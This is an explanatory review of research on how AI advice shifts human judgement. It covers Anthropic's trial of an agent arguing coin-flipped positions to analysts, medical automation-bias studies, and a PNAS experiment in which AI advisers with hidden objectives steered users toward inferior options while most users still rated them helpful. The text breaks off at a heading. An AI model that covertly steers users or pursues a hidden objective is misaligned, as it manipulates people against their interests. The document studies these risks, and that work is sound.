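Once researchers have estimated the effect, they can ask people how much the AI influenced them. These ratings track behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's self-rated reliance on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. This does not prove that people were unaware of being influenced, because someone who agrees with the AI for their own reasons should give a low rating. Agreement alone cannot distinguish that person from someone who was influenced without realising it.

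A better test compares the effect of a random lean on people who report an influence with its effect on people who deny one. Even this comparison can mislead. Suppose 100 analysts each have a preference beforehand, and the agent argues against the preference of 50 and for the preference of the other 50. Thirty of the first 50 switch and say that the agent persuaded them. The remaining 70 analysts say, truthfully, that the choice was their own, and 50 of them chose the agent's option because they already preferred it. Agreement in this group is 71%, well above 50%, even though the agent influenced none of them.

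Researchers can avoid this trap by recording people's preferences before they see the AI's output. They can also compare how often people followed the agent among those who credited it and those who did not. In the invented case, everyone who credited the agent had followed it, compared with 71% of the others. *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report from Obozrevatel, describes a different pattern in the Anthropic trial, where the agent had about the same effect on analysts who considered the final recommendation their own as on those who credited the agent. That is hard to explain if the analysts were reporting its influence accurately.

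Researchers can also test source recall. After the decision, they list several arguments and ask whether the person read each one in the file, got it from the AI or thought of it themselves. The list should include plausible arguments that appeared in neither the file nor the AI's output. If people claim 40% of the AI's arguments as their own but also claim 35% of the invented ones, most of the apparent misattribution may be guesswork. Pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues "remembered" cues that had never appeared, which shows why this control is necessary.

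Researchers can also compare people's written reasons with the AI's arguments. Some will match by coincidence, because competent people often think of the same points. Randomizing which option the AI favors provides a benchmark here too. Suppose 70% of people whose AI argued for option A cite its main argument, and 25% of people who chose A against their AI's advice also cite it. Then some of the 70% would have thought of it unprompted. The comparison is rough, because people who resisted the AI may differ from those who followed it. A raw figure, such as the 77% of analysts who reused their agent's arguments, includes any such coincidences.

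People have less reason to conceal an influence when they answer a private questionnaire that has no consequences for their job, but they cannot report an influence they never noticed.

### Why one decision-maker cannot see a small shift

Suppose a recruiter invites half of all borderline candidates to interview, and an AI tool raises this to 55%. In 100 borderline cases, that adds five invitations on average. But the number of invitations also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so the tool's effect is no larger than an ordinary fluctuation. Examining individual cases does not reveal the effect either, because either decision is reasonable for a borderline candidate.

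To estimate how many cases would reveal such a shift, compare n decisions made with the tool and n made without it. When both shares are near 50%, each has a variance of about 0.25 / n. The standard error of the difference between them is therefore

standard error = √(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(1 / 2n)

A difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To exceed that mark 80% of the time, which researchers call 80% power, the true difference d must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it:

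d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1 / 2n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2.80² / 2d² ≈ 3.92 / d²

| True shift | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 50% to 70% | about 100 |
| From 50% to 60% | about 390 |
| From 50% to 55% | about 1,570 |
| From 50% to 51% | about 39,200 |

Using the exact variance for each share lowers these numbers slightly, for example to about 1,560 for the five-point shift. If a recruiter had 500 borderline cases a year and decided a random half of them without the tool, detecting a five-point shift would take more than six years. By then the applicants, the jobs and probably the tool would have changed.

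Across 100,000 borderline cases, the same five-point shift means 5,000 additional invitations, far outside the chance variation of about 160. An organisation's decisions can therefore be substantially skewed even when its staff can defend each one. A small audit can also miss the skew. With 200 cases in each group, a test would detect a five-point shift only about 17% of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the decisions are not skewed.

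These numbers assume that the cases are independent. Decisions by the same person resemble one another, so an experiment that gives the tool to some people and not to others needs a sample larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per person and r is the correlation between that person's decisions. With 20 cases per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which raises the required sample from 1,570 to about 3,060. Randomising case by case for each person largely avoids this increase.

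The Anthropic trial could detect its main effect with only 50 analysts because that effect was large. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller: 54% of analysts supported expanding the programme when the agent favoured expansion, compared with 36% when it did not. By the formula above, reliably detecting an 18-point difference takes about 120 people in each group.

### Measuring influence at work

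Organisations seldom let researchers plant errors in real decisions, but how they introduce and run a tool sometimes creates a usable comparison. Researchers have drawn on such comparisons in courts, child-welfare agencies and elsewhere.

**Score cut-offs.** Suppose a tool labels every case with a score of 70 or more "high risk". Cases scoring 69 and 70 should be almost alike, so a jump in refusals between them probably comes from the label. This comparison estimates the label's effect only near the cut-off. It fails if staff can adjust the inputs to get the score they want, or if another rule, such as a compulsory second review, also starts at 70.

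When offices receive a tool at different times (a **staggered introduction**), researchers can compare changes in offices that have it with changes in those still waiting. If refusals rise from 40% to 46% in the first group and from 40% to 43% in the second, the estimated effect is three percentage points. This assumes that, without the tool, refusals would have followed the same trend in both groups. The estimate also includes the effects of everything that arrived with the tool, including training, new forms and pressure to work faster.

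**Randomised display.** A tool can score every case but show the score for only a random half. Comparing decisions between shown and hidden cases with the same score gives the cleanest estimate of the effect of seeing it. But people may learn the tool's pattern and apply it to cases where the score is hidden, just as Vicente and Matute's participants kept making the AI's errors after its help was removed. Decisions in the two halves would then differ less, and the study would underestimate the tool's full influence.

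**Accidental faults.** Sometimes software temporarily displays wrong scores, and the organisation can later reconstruct the right ones. Researchers can then check whether decisions followed the displayed score or the correct one. The fault resembles a planted error, except that the decisions are real and nobody was expecting a test. The comparison is sound only if the fault affected cases more or less at random. An error that affected only files with missing data would select unusual cases, in which staff might have had little other information.

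These designs estimate how much the tool changed decisions. To learn whether staff were aware of that influence, researchers would also have to compare the estimates with interviews or the reasons recorded in the files.

### What laboratory results can miss

The tools in laboratory studies are wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events out of 100, and half of the advice in the third experiment by Bogert and colleagues was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, but they selected the reviews so that its advice was wrong half the time. This gave them enough errors to study, but it also affected whether the advice appeared useful.

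Their participants judged 55.5% of reviews correctly alone and 53.9% after advice. The paired measures roughly explain this fall. If the advice is right half the time regardless of the person's first answer, the expected change in accuracy is the share of answers corrected minus the share spoiled:

(0.445 × 0.50 × 0.296) − (0.555 × 0.50 × 0.281) ≈ −0.012

With the model's normal accuracy of 86%, the same switching behaviour would give

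(0.445 × 0.86 × 0.296) − (0.555 × 0.14 × 0.281) ≈ +0.091

Accuracy would rise to about 65% instead of falling. People might switch more often if the tool were visibly better, and they might also check it less, as people tend to do with reliable systems. A laboratory study with many planted errors may therefore overstate how many bad decisions a tool causes in total but understate the chance that someone will follow a rare error.

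One remedy is to use a working AI with its own errors, as Rosbach and colleagues did. Their model's estimates were highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many others, partly because the images came from several datasets and the model was trained on only one. These errors are more realistic than invented ones, but researchers have less control over how many occur and where. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 15 used an actual AI and seven used a simulated one.

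Participants also differ from the people who make high-stakes decisions. Twenty of those 22 studies used novices, who may be easier to sway than an experienced official and have less at stake. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct answer. Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments on film questions suggest that small payments reduce reliance on bad advice only a little, but a doctor who must face the patient, or an official whose refusal may be appealed, has reasons to be careful that such payments don't reproduce. Long queues and boredom can also make people less careful at work, and a 20-minute session with 16 cases is unlikely to recreate those conditions.

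Taking part in a study can alter behaviour. Someone who guesses that an experiment is about trust in AI may start looking for traps, or may follow the AI because the experimenters seem to want that. Researchers therefore often conceal the purpose and ask participants at the end what they thought it was. Asking for an answer before showing the AI's advice can also alter behaviour, because it makes people form an opinion first, and they may feel committed to it. In many offices, people see the AI output first. Only four of the 22 studies presented the task and the advice together, so most of this evidence comes from people who answered before seeing the advice, which may protect their judgement better than ordinary practice does.

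### When an effect is evidence of automation bias

A person can follow wrong advice without showing automation bias. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual standard, following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, depends on information people did not have. They define reliance as the probability that someone follows the AI when its answer differs from their own. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same evidence and knows how often the person and the AI are each right in such cases.

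An invented example shows the difference. A doctor and an AI disagree about 100 scans, each either healthy or diseased. The AI is right about 70 of them. It is right about 54 of the 60 sharp scans but only 16 of the 40 blurred ones, where the doctor is right about the other 24.

| Doctor's approach | Times the doctor follows the AI | Wrong recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
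| Always follow the AI | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Follow it on 60 scans picked at random | 60 | 18 | 54 |
| Follow it on sharp images only | 60 | 6 | 78 |

A doctor who follows the AI on randomly chosen scans accepts fewer wrong recommendations than one who always follows it, but makes 16 more errors overall. Guo and colleagues would attribute the second doctor's loss of eight correct decisions to relying on the AI too often. They would attribute the first doctor's loss of 24 to following it on the wrong scans, because this doctor relies on it as often as the ideal decision-maker does. Telling the first doctor to trust the AI less would not help, but showing which images it handles badly might.

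If the doctor could not see any difference between the scans, always following the AI would be the best policy, and all 30 resulting errors would be an unavoidable result of using a good but imperfect tool. To establish automation bias, researchers must therefore show that the person had better evidence available and neglected it. Skitka's simulator met this condition because the students could see a reliable gauge. Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions met it less clearly because participants could only rely on memory or decline to answer.

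## Do people notice that an AI has moved their judgement?

People are often wrong about what caused their own choices, so asking them whether an AI influenced them may not reveal whether it did. The best-known demonstration is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They asked passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet 40% of people picked the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

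Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the process behind a choice, so they infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. For example, the feel of a stocking seems like a plausible reason for preferring it, but its place in a row does not. On this view, people report causes correctly when the real cause happens to be plausible. This is a problem for studies of AI advice. Few professionals would say "I chose this method because the AI mentioned it first", but the AI's argument for the method sounds like a professional reason for choosing it.

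Experience may make people worse at recognising what has influenced their judgement. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listing price anchored them as heavily as it anchored undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. They probably had considered all of those things, but people can accurately describe what they considered and still be wrong about what influenced them.

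### An agent that argued for the side a coin chose

Anthropic's trial of October 2026 is the closest look at this problem with a current AI system. It tested the common assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) to analyse data with an agent's help. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. They had to estimate how a paid advisory programme affected the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or discontinue the programme.

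Before making a recommendation, each analyst made four choices about method on which competent people could disagree. For instance, if the programme persuades farmers to buy more fertiliser, it may look good when judged by crop yield per hectare but poor when judged by yield per unit of operating cost. Five separate coin flips decided which side the agent took on each of the four choices and on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

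*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the pairs of options, and Obozrevatel gives the agreement rate for each choice. The last column is 2 × agreement − 1, the formula for a random lean.

| Choice | The two options | Analysts who took the agent's side | Approximate effect of reversing the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | 92% | 84 points |
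| Weighting | By production, or every farm equally | 90% | 80 points |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels, or difference-in-differences (comparing changes over time) | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | All members, or enrolled farms only | 81% | 62 points |

The average agreement of 86% corresponds to the 72-point effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues report. If the four choices were independent, about 55% of analysts would have followed the agent on all four (0.92 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.81), compared with 6% by chance.

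Analysts who had already taken a side often switched when the agent disagreed, but most of its influence probably took a different form. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option". KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one, and that the researchers suspect many analysts had no opinion at that point. In 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent rarely explained why a competent person might prefer the other option.

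Such influence may be hard to notice mainly because people often have no earlier preference for the AI to change. An analyst who switches away from a preferred method can remember changing their mind, but one who had no preference and agreed with a sound argument has no change to remember. If someone later asks whether the AI changed their mind, the second analyst can honestly say no, even though they would probably have chosen the other method if the AI had argued for it.

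### From the method to the recommendation

The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Its lean moved recommendations by an estimated 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. That is the probability of a result at least this strong if the lean had no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. TecnoAndroid notes that the p-value was 0.037 without adjustment for the analysts' characteristics, and that both tests were one-sided, meaning they counted only differences in the direction of the agent's lean. A one-sided value of 0.069 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to +40 points, so the trial is compatible with either no direct effect on the recommendation or a large one.

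According to Obozrevatel, the researchers explain the weaker effect by the fact that analysts at this stage had a numerical estimate and a threshold to compare it with, a productivity gain of 3–4%, which left less room for judgement. But the agent had already helped to shape the estimate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the programme raises yield per hectare by 5% and yield per operating cost by 2%. An analyst whose agent argued for the first measure would find a gain above the threshold and recommend expansion, while an analyst whose agent argued for the second would recommend closure. The agents could cause this difference without saying anything about the recommendation, because each analyst would be following their own estimate.

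The 17 points exclude this indirect route because separate coin flips set the earlier leans. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the leans on the four choices of method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This result deserves some caution, both because it is exploratory and because four coin flips have 16 possible outcomes, which leaves only about three of the 50 analysts for each. A model can easily fit chance patterns in groups that small. Still, the arithmetic of the threshold makes an indirect effect likely, and an organisation that watches only for pressure on the final decision would miss it.

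Herdağdelen and colleagues also checked whether the agent's lean made analysts recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, such as expansion when the estimated gain was too low. That would be much closer to automation bias, because the analyst would be setting aside better evidence already on the screen. The estimated effect was 23 points, but it could well be chance (p = 0.110). The trial gives strong evidence that an agent can settle open questions of method, but much weaker evidence that it can lead analysts to recommend against their own results.

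### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% of those who answered the questionnaire rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick reports that those who had always taken the agent's side were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. Wright (2026) adds in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six analysts guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected that a coin flip had decided the agent's position.

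Their written justifications were less complete. In them, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and 15% mentioned the agent. If both percentages are shares of the same group, at least 62% repeated one of the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent.

These analysts may still have remembered where their reasons came from. The researchers asked why a choice was right, and "the agent suggested it" is a poor answer. Some analysts may also have gone along with the agent to finish the task and then needed something to write. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave this open, saying that the agent's leans settled most of the analysis whether people "were persuaded or went along".

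The question about ownership comes closer to testing awareness. The agent had about the same effect on analysts who called the recommendation their own as on those who credited the agent. However, each group had only about 25 people, who each made four choices of method, so a gap of up to ten percentage points in agreement could easily have been chance. "My own" is also ambiguous. An analyst may mean that they thought of the recommendation unaided, or that they examined it, agree with it and will answer for it. Analysts who mean the second can still know that the idea came from an AI.

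The analysts' written reasons could not have revealed the influence to anyone else, whatever the analysts themselves knew. There were good arguments both for measuring yield per hectare and for measuring yield per operating cost. Either argument could justify an analyst's choice without explaining why the analyst preferred it to the alternative. The coin flip explains much of that preference, and no analyst had access to it. A manager reading the justification would find a competent argument and have no reason to ask further. Turner makes a similar point about data analysis in general, that work can look sound, with correct code and calculations, while depending on choices its author barely considered.

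An analyst would have needed a comparison to detect the slant, for example a second agent arguing the other side, but each analyst saw only one agent. Even with perfect introspection, analysts could have noticed that the agent's argument persuaded them, but not that the agent's position was arbitrary.

### Limits of the trial

An agent without the trial's strengthened leans may argue less persistently, but it would not necessarily be neutral. KIberblick describes a check in which an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Each choice had two options, so an agent picking at random would produce any one of the 32 possible combinations in only about 3% of runs. The default agent clearly has preferences of its own, but the check does not show how hard it presses them on a user.

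The analysts knew the methods but not the field, though slightly under a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. Wright suggests that experienced farmers or board members of a cooperative might have been less willing to follow the agent. This seems plausible for the choice of productivity measure, since someone who has run a farm would probably already have a view. It seems less plausible for the statistical method of comparison, which a farmer would have little basis for judging. The estate agents knew their trade well, and the listing price still influenced them.

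The study used only one task, with synthetic data, and no real farm was at stake. Anthropic was also studying its own product. Its researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, which limits the freedom to pick the analysis with the best result, but according to KIberblick they did so after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration hardly matters for the choices of method, since no reasonable analysis would make a 72-point effect disappear. It matters more for the recommendation, where one analysis falls below the conventional threshold for statistical significance and another above it. A replication by an outside group, using another company's agent and several tasks, would settle more than further analysis of these 50 people.

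Mediafax reports that six of the 11 analysts who worked without an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. The analysts without an agent also took longer, a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. The two groups were not comparable, so the agent may not account for the whole difference. Still, an agent can improve the parts of an analysis that can be checked while also deciding the parts that nobody can check. An analyst who sees the improvement may reasonably trust the agent more, and then extend that trust to questions where there is no special reason to think the agent is right.

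### An adviser with a hidden objective

In Anthropic's trial, following the agent did not lead anyone to a wrong answer. An experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, published in the journal PNAS in September 2026, examined advice that did lead people to wrong answers. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people considered everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, or handling a fight with a close friend. The researchers gave each decision four options and designed one to be the best. People rated the options, talked with an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again.

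There were three kinds of adviser. The first was neutral. The second had a hidden objective. Its instructions gave it 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and nothing for the best one. The third had the same objective and a set of established influence tactics. The inferior options had recognisable faults. In the financial scenarios, they included a product that did not exist and one that would lock the buyer into a subscription. In the emotional scenarios, they included avoiding the problem and blaming oneself.

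The advisers with hidden objectives multiplied people's odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of people would otherwise prefer the inferior option, the odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying them by five gives 5 to 4, or about 56%. The shifts reached 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones.

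Most people nevertheless called their adviser helpful:

| Adviser | Rated helpful, financial decisions | Rated helpful, emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden objective | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden objective and influence tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The ratings fell somewhat, so they carry some information, but a favourable rating is only weak evidence that an adviser is neutral. Suppose that half of all financial advisers are neutral and half have the hidden objective. If someone calls their adviser helpful, the chance that it has the hidden objective is 47% (86.8 / (86.8 + 97.5)), barely below the 50% they would have assumed without a rating. For emotional decisions, the chance is still almost exactly 50%.

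An unfavourable rating is more informative than a favourable one. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of people did not call the adviser with the hidden objective helpful, compared with 2.5% for the neutral one. If people were equally likely to get either adviser, someone with a complaint would have an 84% chance of having the slanted one. But each percentage probably comes from only about 40 people, so the calculation rests on a handful of complaints and the 84% figure could be far off. Even so, an organisation looking for a slanted tool would probably learn more from following up a few complaints than from a high average score.

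Adding influence tactics did not reliably increase the shift in preferences, although advisers that used them received lower ratings. If that pattern is real, an adviser that quietly favours one option is about as effective as one that also applies pressure, and is harder to spot. This resembles Anthropic's result, in which an honest case for one side was enough to influence people. Warning people about flattery, urgency and other familiar persuasion tactics would do little to protect them from either kind of influence.

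Some of Sabour and colleagues' participants said, without being prompted, that the adviser might have ulterior motives. The faults in the inferior options may have made them suspicious, because a person steered towards a product that doesn't exist has a fair chance of noticing something odd. Anthropic's analysts had no such clue, since both of their options were sound. People probably notice influence more often when it steers them towards a bad option, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to test this. Suspicion also doesn't necessarily protect people, and whether it did here depends on whether the suspicious participants moved less than the rest.

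People stated preferences in hypothetical decisions instead of spending money. The advisers also had profiles of each user's personality, which an ordinary chatbot may lack. And a helpfulness rating doesn't directly measure whether users noticed the adviser's influence. An adviser can help someone set out the options clearly and still steer them to the wrong one, in which case a rating of "helpful" is partly accurate. The experiment is good evidence that users' satisfaction is a poor test of whether advice served them, but only indirect evidence about whether they noticed being influenced.

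### When many teams use the same model

People who cannot tell that an AI has shifted their judgement might hope to find out by comparing it with other people's. A surgeon with odd habits, for example, learns of them when colleagues disagree. But the comparison works only if the colleagues formed their views independently, and people who consult the same AI model have not entirely done so.

Models can be very consistent in their preferences. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* gave three of Anthropic's models the same list of 20 coffees and asked each model to buy one, 50 times in fresh sessions. Claude Opus 5 chose the same medium roast 48 times, explaining that it was "the safest crowd-pleaser" for a buyer who had stated no preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 favoured the most-reviewed coffee, a dark roast. The test was informal and the choice trivial,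 but it shows how one model can give thousands of separate users the same answer to a question with no right answer, while a different model gives another.

Herdağdelen and colleagues, quoted by Wright, warn that apparent consensus in science and policy, including AI safety research, may "reflect the model's priors rather than independent judgment". Readers normally treat the same conclusion from several research teams as much stronger evidence than one team's result.

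Agreement between teams can mislead when they all use the same AI model. Suppose ten teams each choose between two equally defensible methods. If they decide independently and are equally likely to choose either method, at least nine will agree about 2% of the time. If they all use a model that leans towards one method, and each team follows it with a probability of 86%, as in Anthropic's trial, at least nine will agree about 58% of the time. An outsider who sees nine teams choose the same method would naturally infer that it is the better one.

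The loss of independence can be calculated. Let f be the probability that a team follows the model's lean, and assume that the lean is as likely to favour one option as the other and that the teams have nothing else in common. The correlation between any two teams' choices is then

r = (2f − 1)²

and n teams provide as much information as this number of independent ones:

equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

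| Teams that follow the model's lean | Correlation between two teams | 10 teams are worth | 100 teams are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no influence) | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 7.4 | 20.2 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 86% | 0.52 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

If teams follow the model at the rate seen in the trial, a hundred teams provide less evidence than two independent ones, and adding more teams would barely help. The trial strengthened the model's leans, so the lower rates may be more realistic for ordinary work. But even if teams follow the model only 60% of the time, which would be hard to detect in any one team, a hundred teams provide only about as much evidence as twenty independent ones.

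Experts' judgements were never fully independent, even before AI. Experts read the same textbooks, attend the same conferences and copy the methods of well-known papers, so those who use AI should be compared with a profession whose judgements are already somewhat correlated. But people argue about a profession's conventions in print and know roughly who disagrees. A model's default has no such history of debate, and users may not realise that the model has a default. The default may still be a good choice. If there are sound reasons for it, the teams that follow it will do well, and their agreement will be misleading only about how many people have examined the question.

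Using different models should help, as long as their leans differ. If five of the ten teams used one model and five used another with an unrelated lean, the ten would count as about 3.3 independent teams at the trial's rate, up from 1.8. That estimate is probably optimistic, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. In the coffee test, two of the three models favoured the same roast.

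The same arithmetic applies to a second opinion within one office. Suppose an analyst chooses a method with an agent's help, and a colleague reviews the question afresh with the same model. If each follows the model's lean 86% of the time, they will agree about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for two people choosing independently between equally good options. Both are likely to take that agreement as a sign of a sound choice, even though neither has met anyone who heard the case for the other option.

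## How far do AI outputs shift medical decisions?

In medicine, a biopsy or a later scan often shows which diagnosis was right, so researchers can count both the errors that AI recommendations cause and the errors they prevent. This was impossible when analysts chose between two defensible methods. But like other laboratory studies, most of the medical experiments include unrealistically many wrong recommendations. They are therefore better evidence of how a wrong recommendation affects a decision than of how often hospitals make wrong decisions because of AI.

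### Reading scans with AI

Radiologists worked with automated suggestions long before language models existed. Computer-aided detection software marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays), and Imaging Technology News (2023) mentions several studies in which it could impair radiologists' performance. People usually blame the software's technical limits. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologist Filippo Pesapane and his colleagues also suspect that radiologists relied too much on the marks or doubted correct first impressions.

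*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of reliance with planted errors. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

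| Readers' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of right ones. The two effects can't be separated because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with readings made without AI. If very experienced readers would have rated 70% of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, a wrong suggestion would have lowered their accuracy by 24.5 percentage points and a right one would have raised it by 12.3, but the table shows only the total of 36.8.

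*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared the same readers' performance with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The AI's errors were real, but the researchers deliberately chose many cases that it got wrong. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. That is equivalent to a reader missing four or five more of the 14 cancers.

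The readers did better with the AI on 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided. Only two did so with the AI, although it had marked three areas. The marks had low suspicion scores, between 10 and 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. The researchers suggest that readers can dismiss a false mark, an option they don't have when the AI fails to mark a cancer.

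Cameras also tracked where the readers looked. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the missed cancers by itself, so some readers may have looked at a tumour and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it. All the readers used the AI in the second round, so the order of the rounds could also have affected the results, although a second look should normally help.

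It is unclear how well experience protects readers from wrong AI advice. Pesapane's team had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, with 30% of the AI's ratings shifted by one category. When readers saw the altered advice before making their own judgement, the least experienced followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), false AI findings on brain scans cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. But the most experienced group had only two readers in Pesapane's study and three in the aneurysm study. The larger mammography experiment suggests that expertise reduces the effect without removing it.

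Pesapane's team also varied when the advice appeared. Readers made the error in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw the altered rating first, and in 61 of 180 (34%) when they saw it after making their own assessment. Assessing the case themselves first seems to have protected them little. However, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians in another study deferred more when they saw the AI's output first.

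### When a tool is biased against some patients

An AI that makes random errors can have the same average accuracy as one whose errors always affect the same kind of patient. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested systematically biased predictions on hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results.

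| AI prediction | Accuracy without an explanation | Accuracy with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Systematically biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians did 11.3 points worse with the biased predictions. Adding explanations reduced that loss by only 2.2 points, a reduction that was not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that an AI could be systematically biased with respect to patients' demographics.

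The standard predictions gained clinicians 2.9 points, so the overall effect of a tool like this depends on how often its bias comes into play. If s is the share of cases with a biased prediction, the gains and losses balance when

11.3 × s = 2.9 × (1 − s)

which gives s ≈ 20%. A hospital where the bias affected one case in ten would still see accuracy rise by about 1.5 points, and a manager looking at that figure would probably keep the tool. But the affected patients would receive a correct diagnosis 61.7% of the time instead of 73%. An average improvement can therefore conceal serious harm to one group, and the hospital would find it only by checking results for each group separately.

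### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how errors in a language model's diagnostic advice affected 44 physicians in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, conventional resources, or both. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

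Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received the errors. They considered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

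The 95% confidence interval for the loss in the reasoning score runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so the errors almost certainly did some harm. The average loss also includes the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on each flawed case was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points per flawed case (28 / 0.7). This estimate is rough because a physician who spotted one error may have started to distrust sound recommendations too, which would spread the loss over more cases.

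Making the advice optional evidently did not prevent the harm. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the planted errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them. The physicians therefore probably had enough evidence to reject the wrong advice, so automation bias is a reasonable description of what happened. The trial could not test whether the 20-hour course reduced the harm, because every participant had taken it. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard with 72 AI-trained physicians.

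### Would wrong advice from a colleague do the same?

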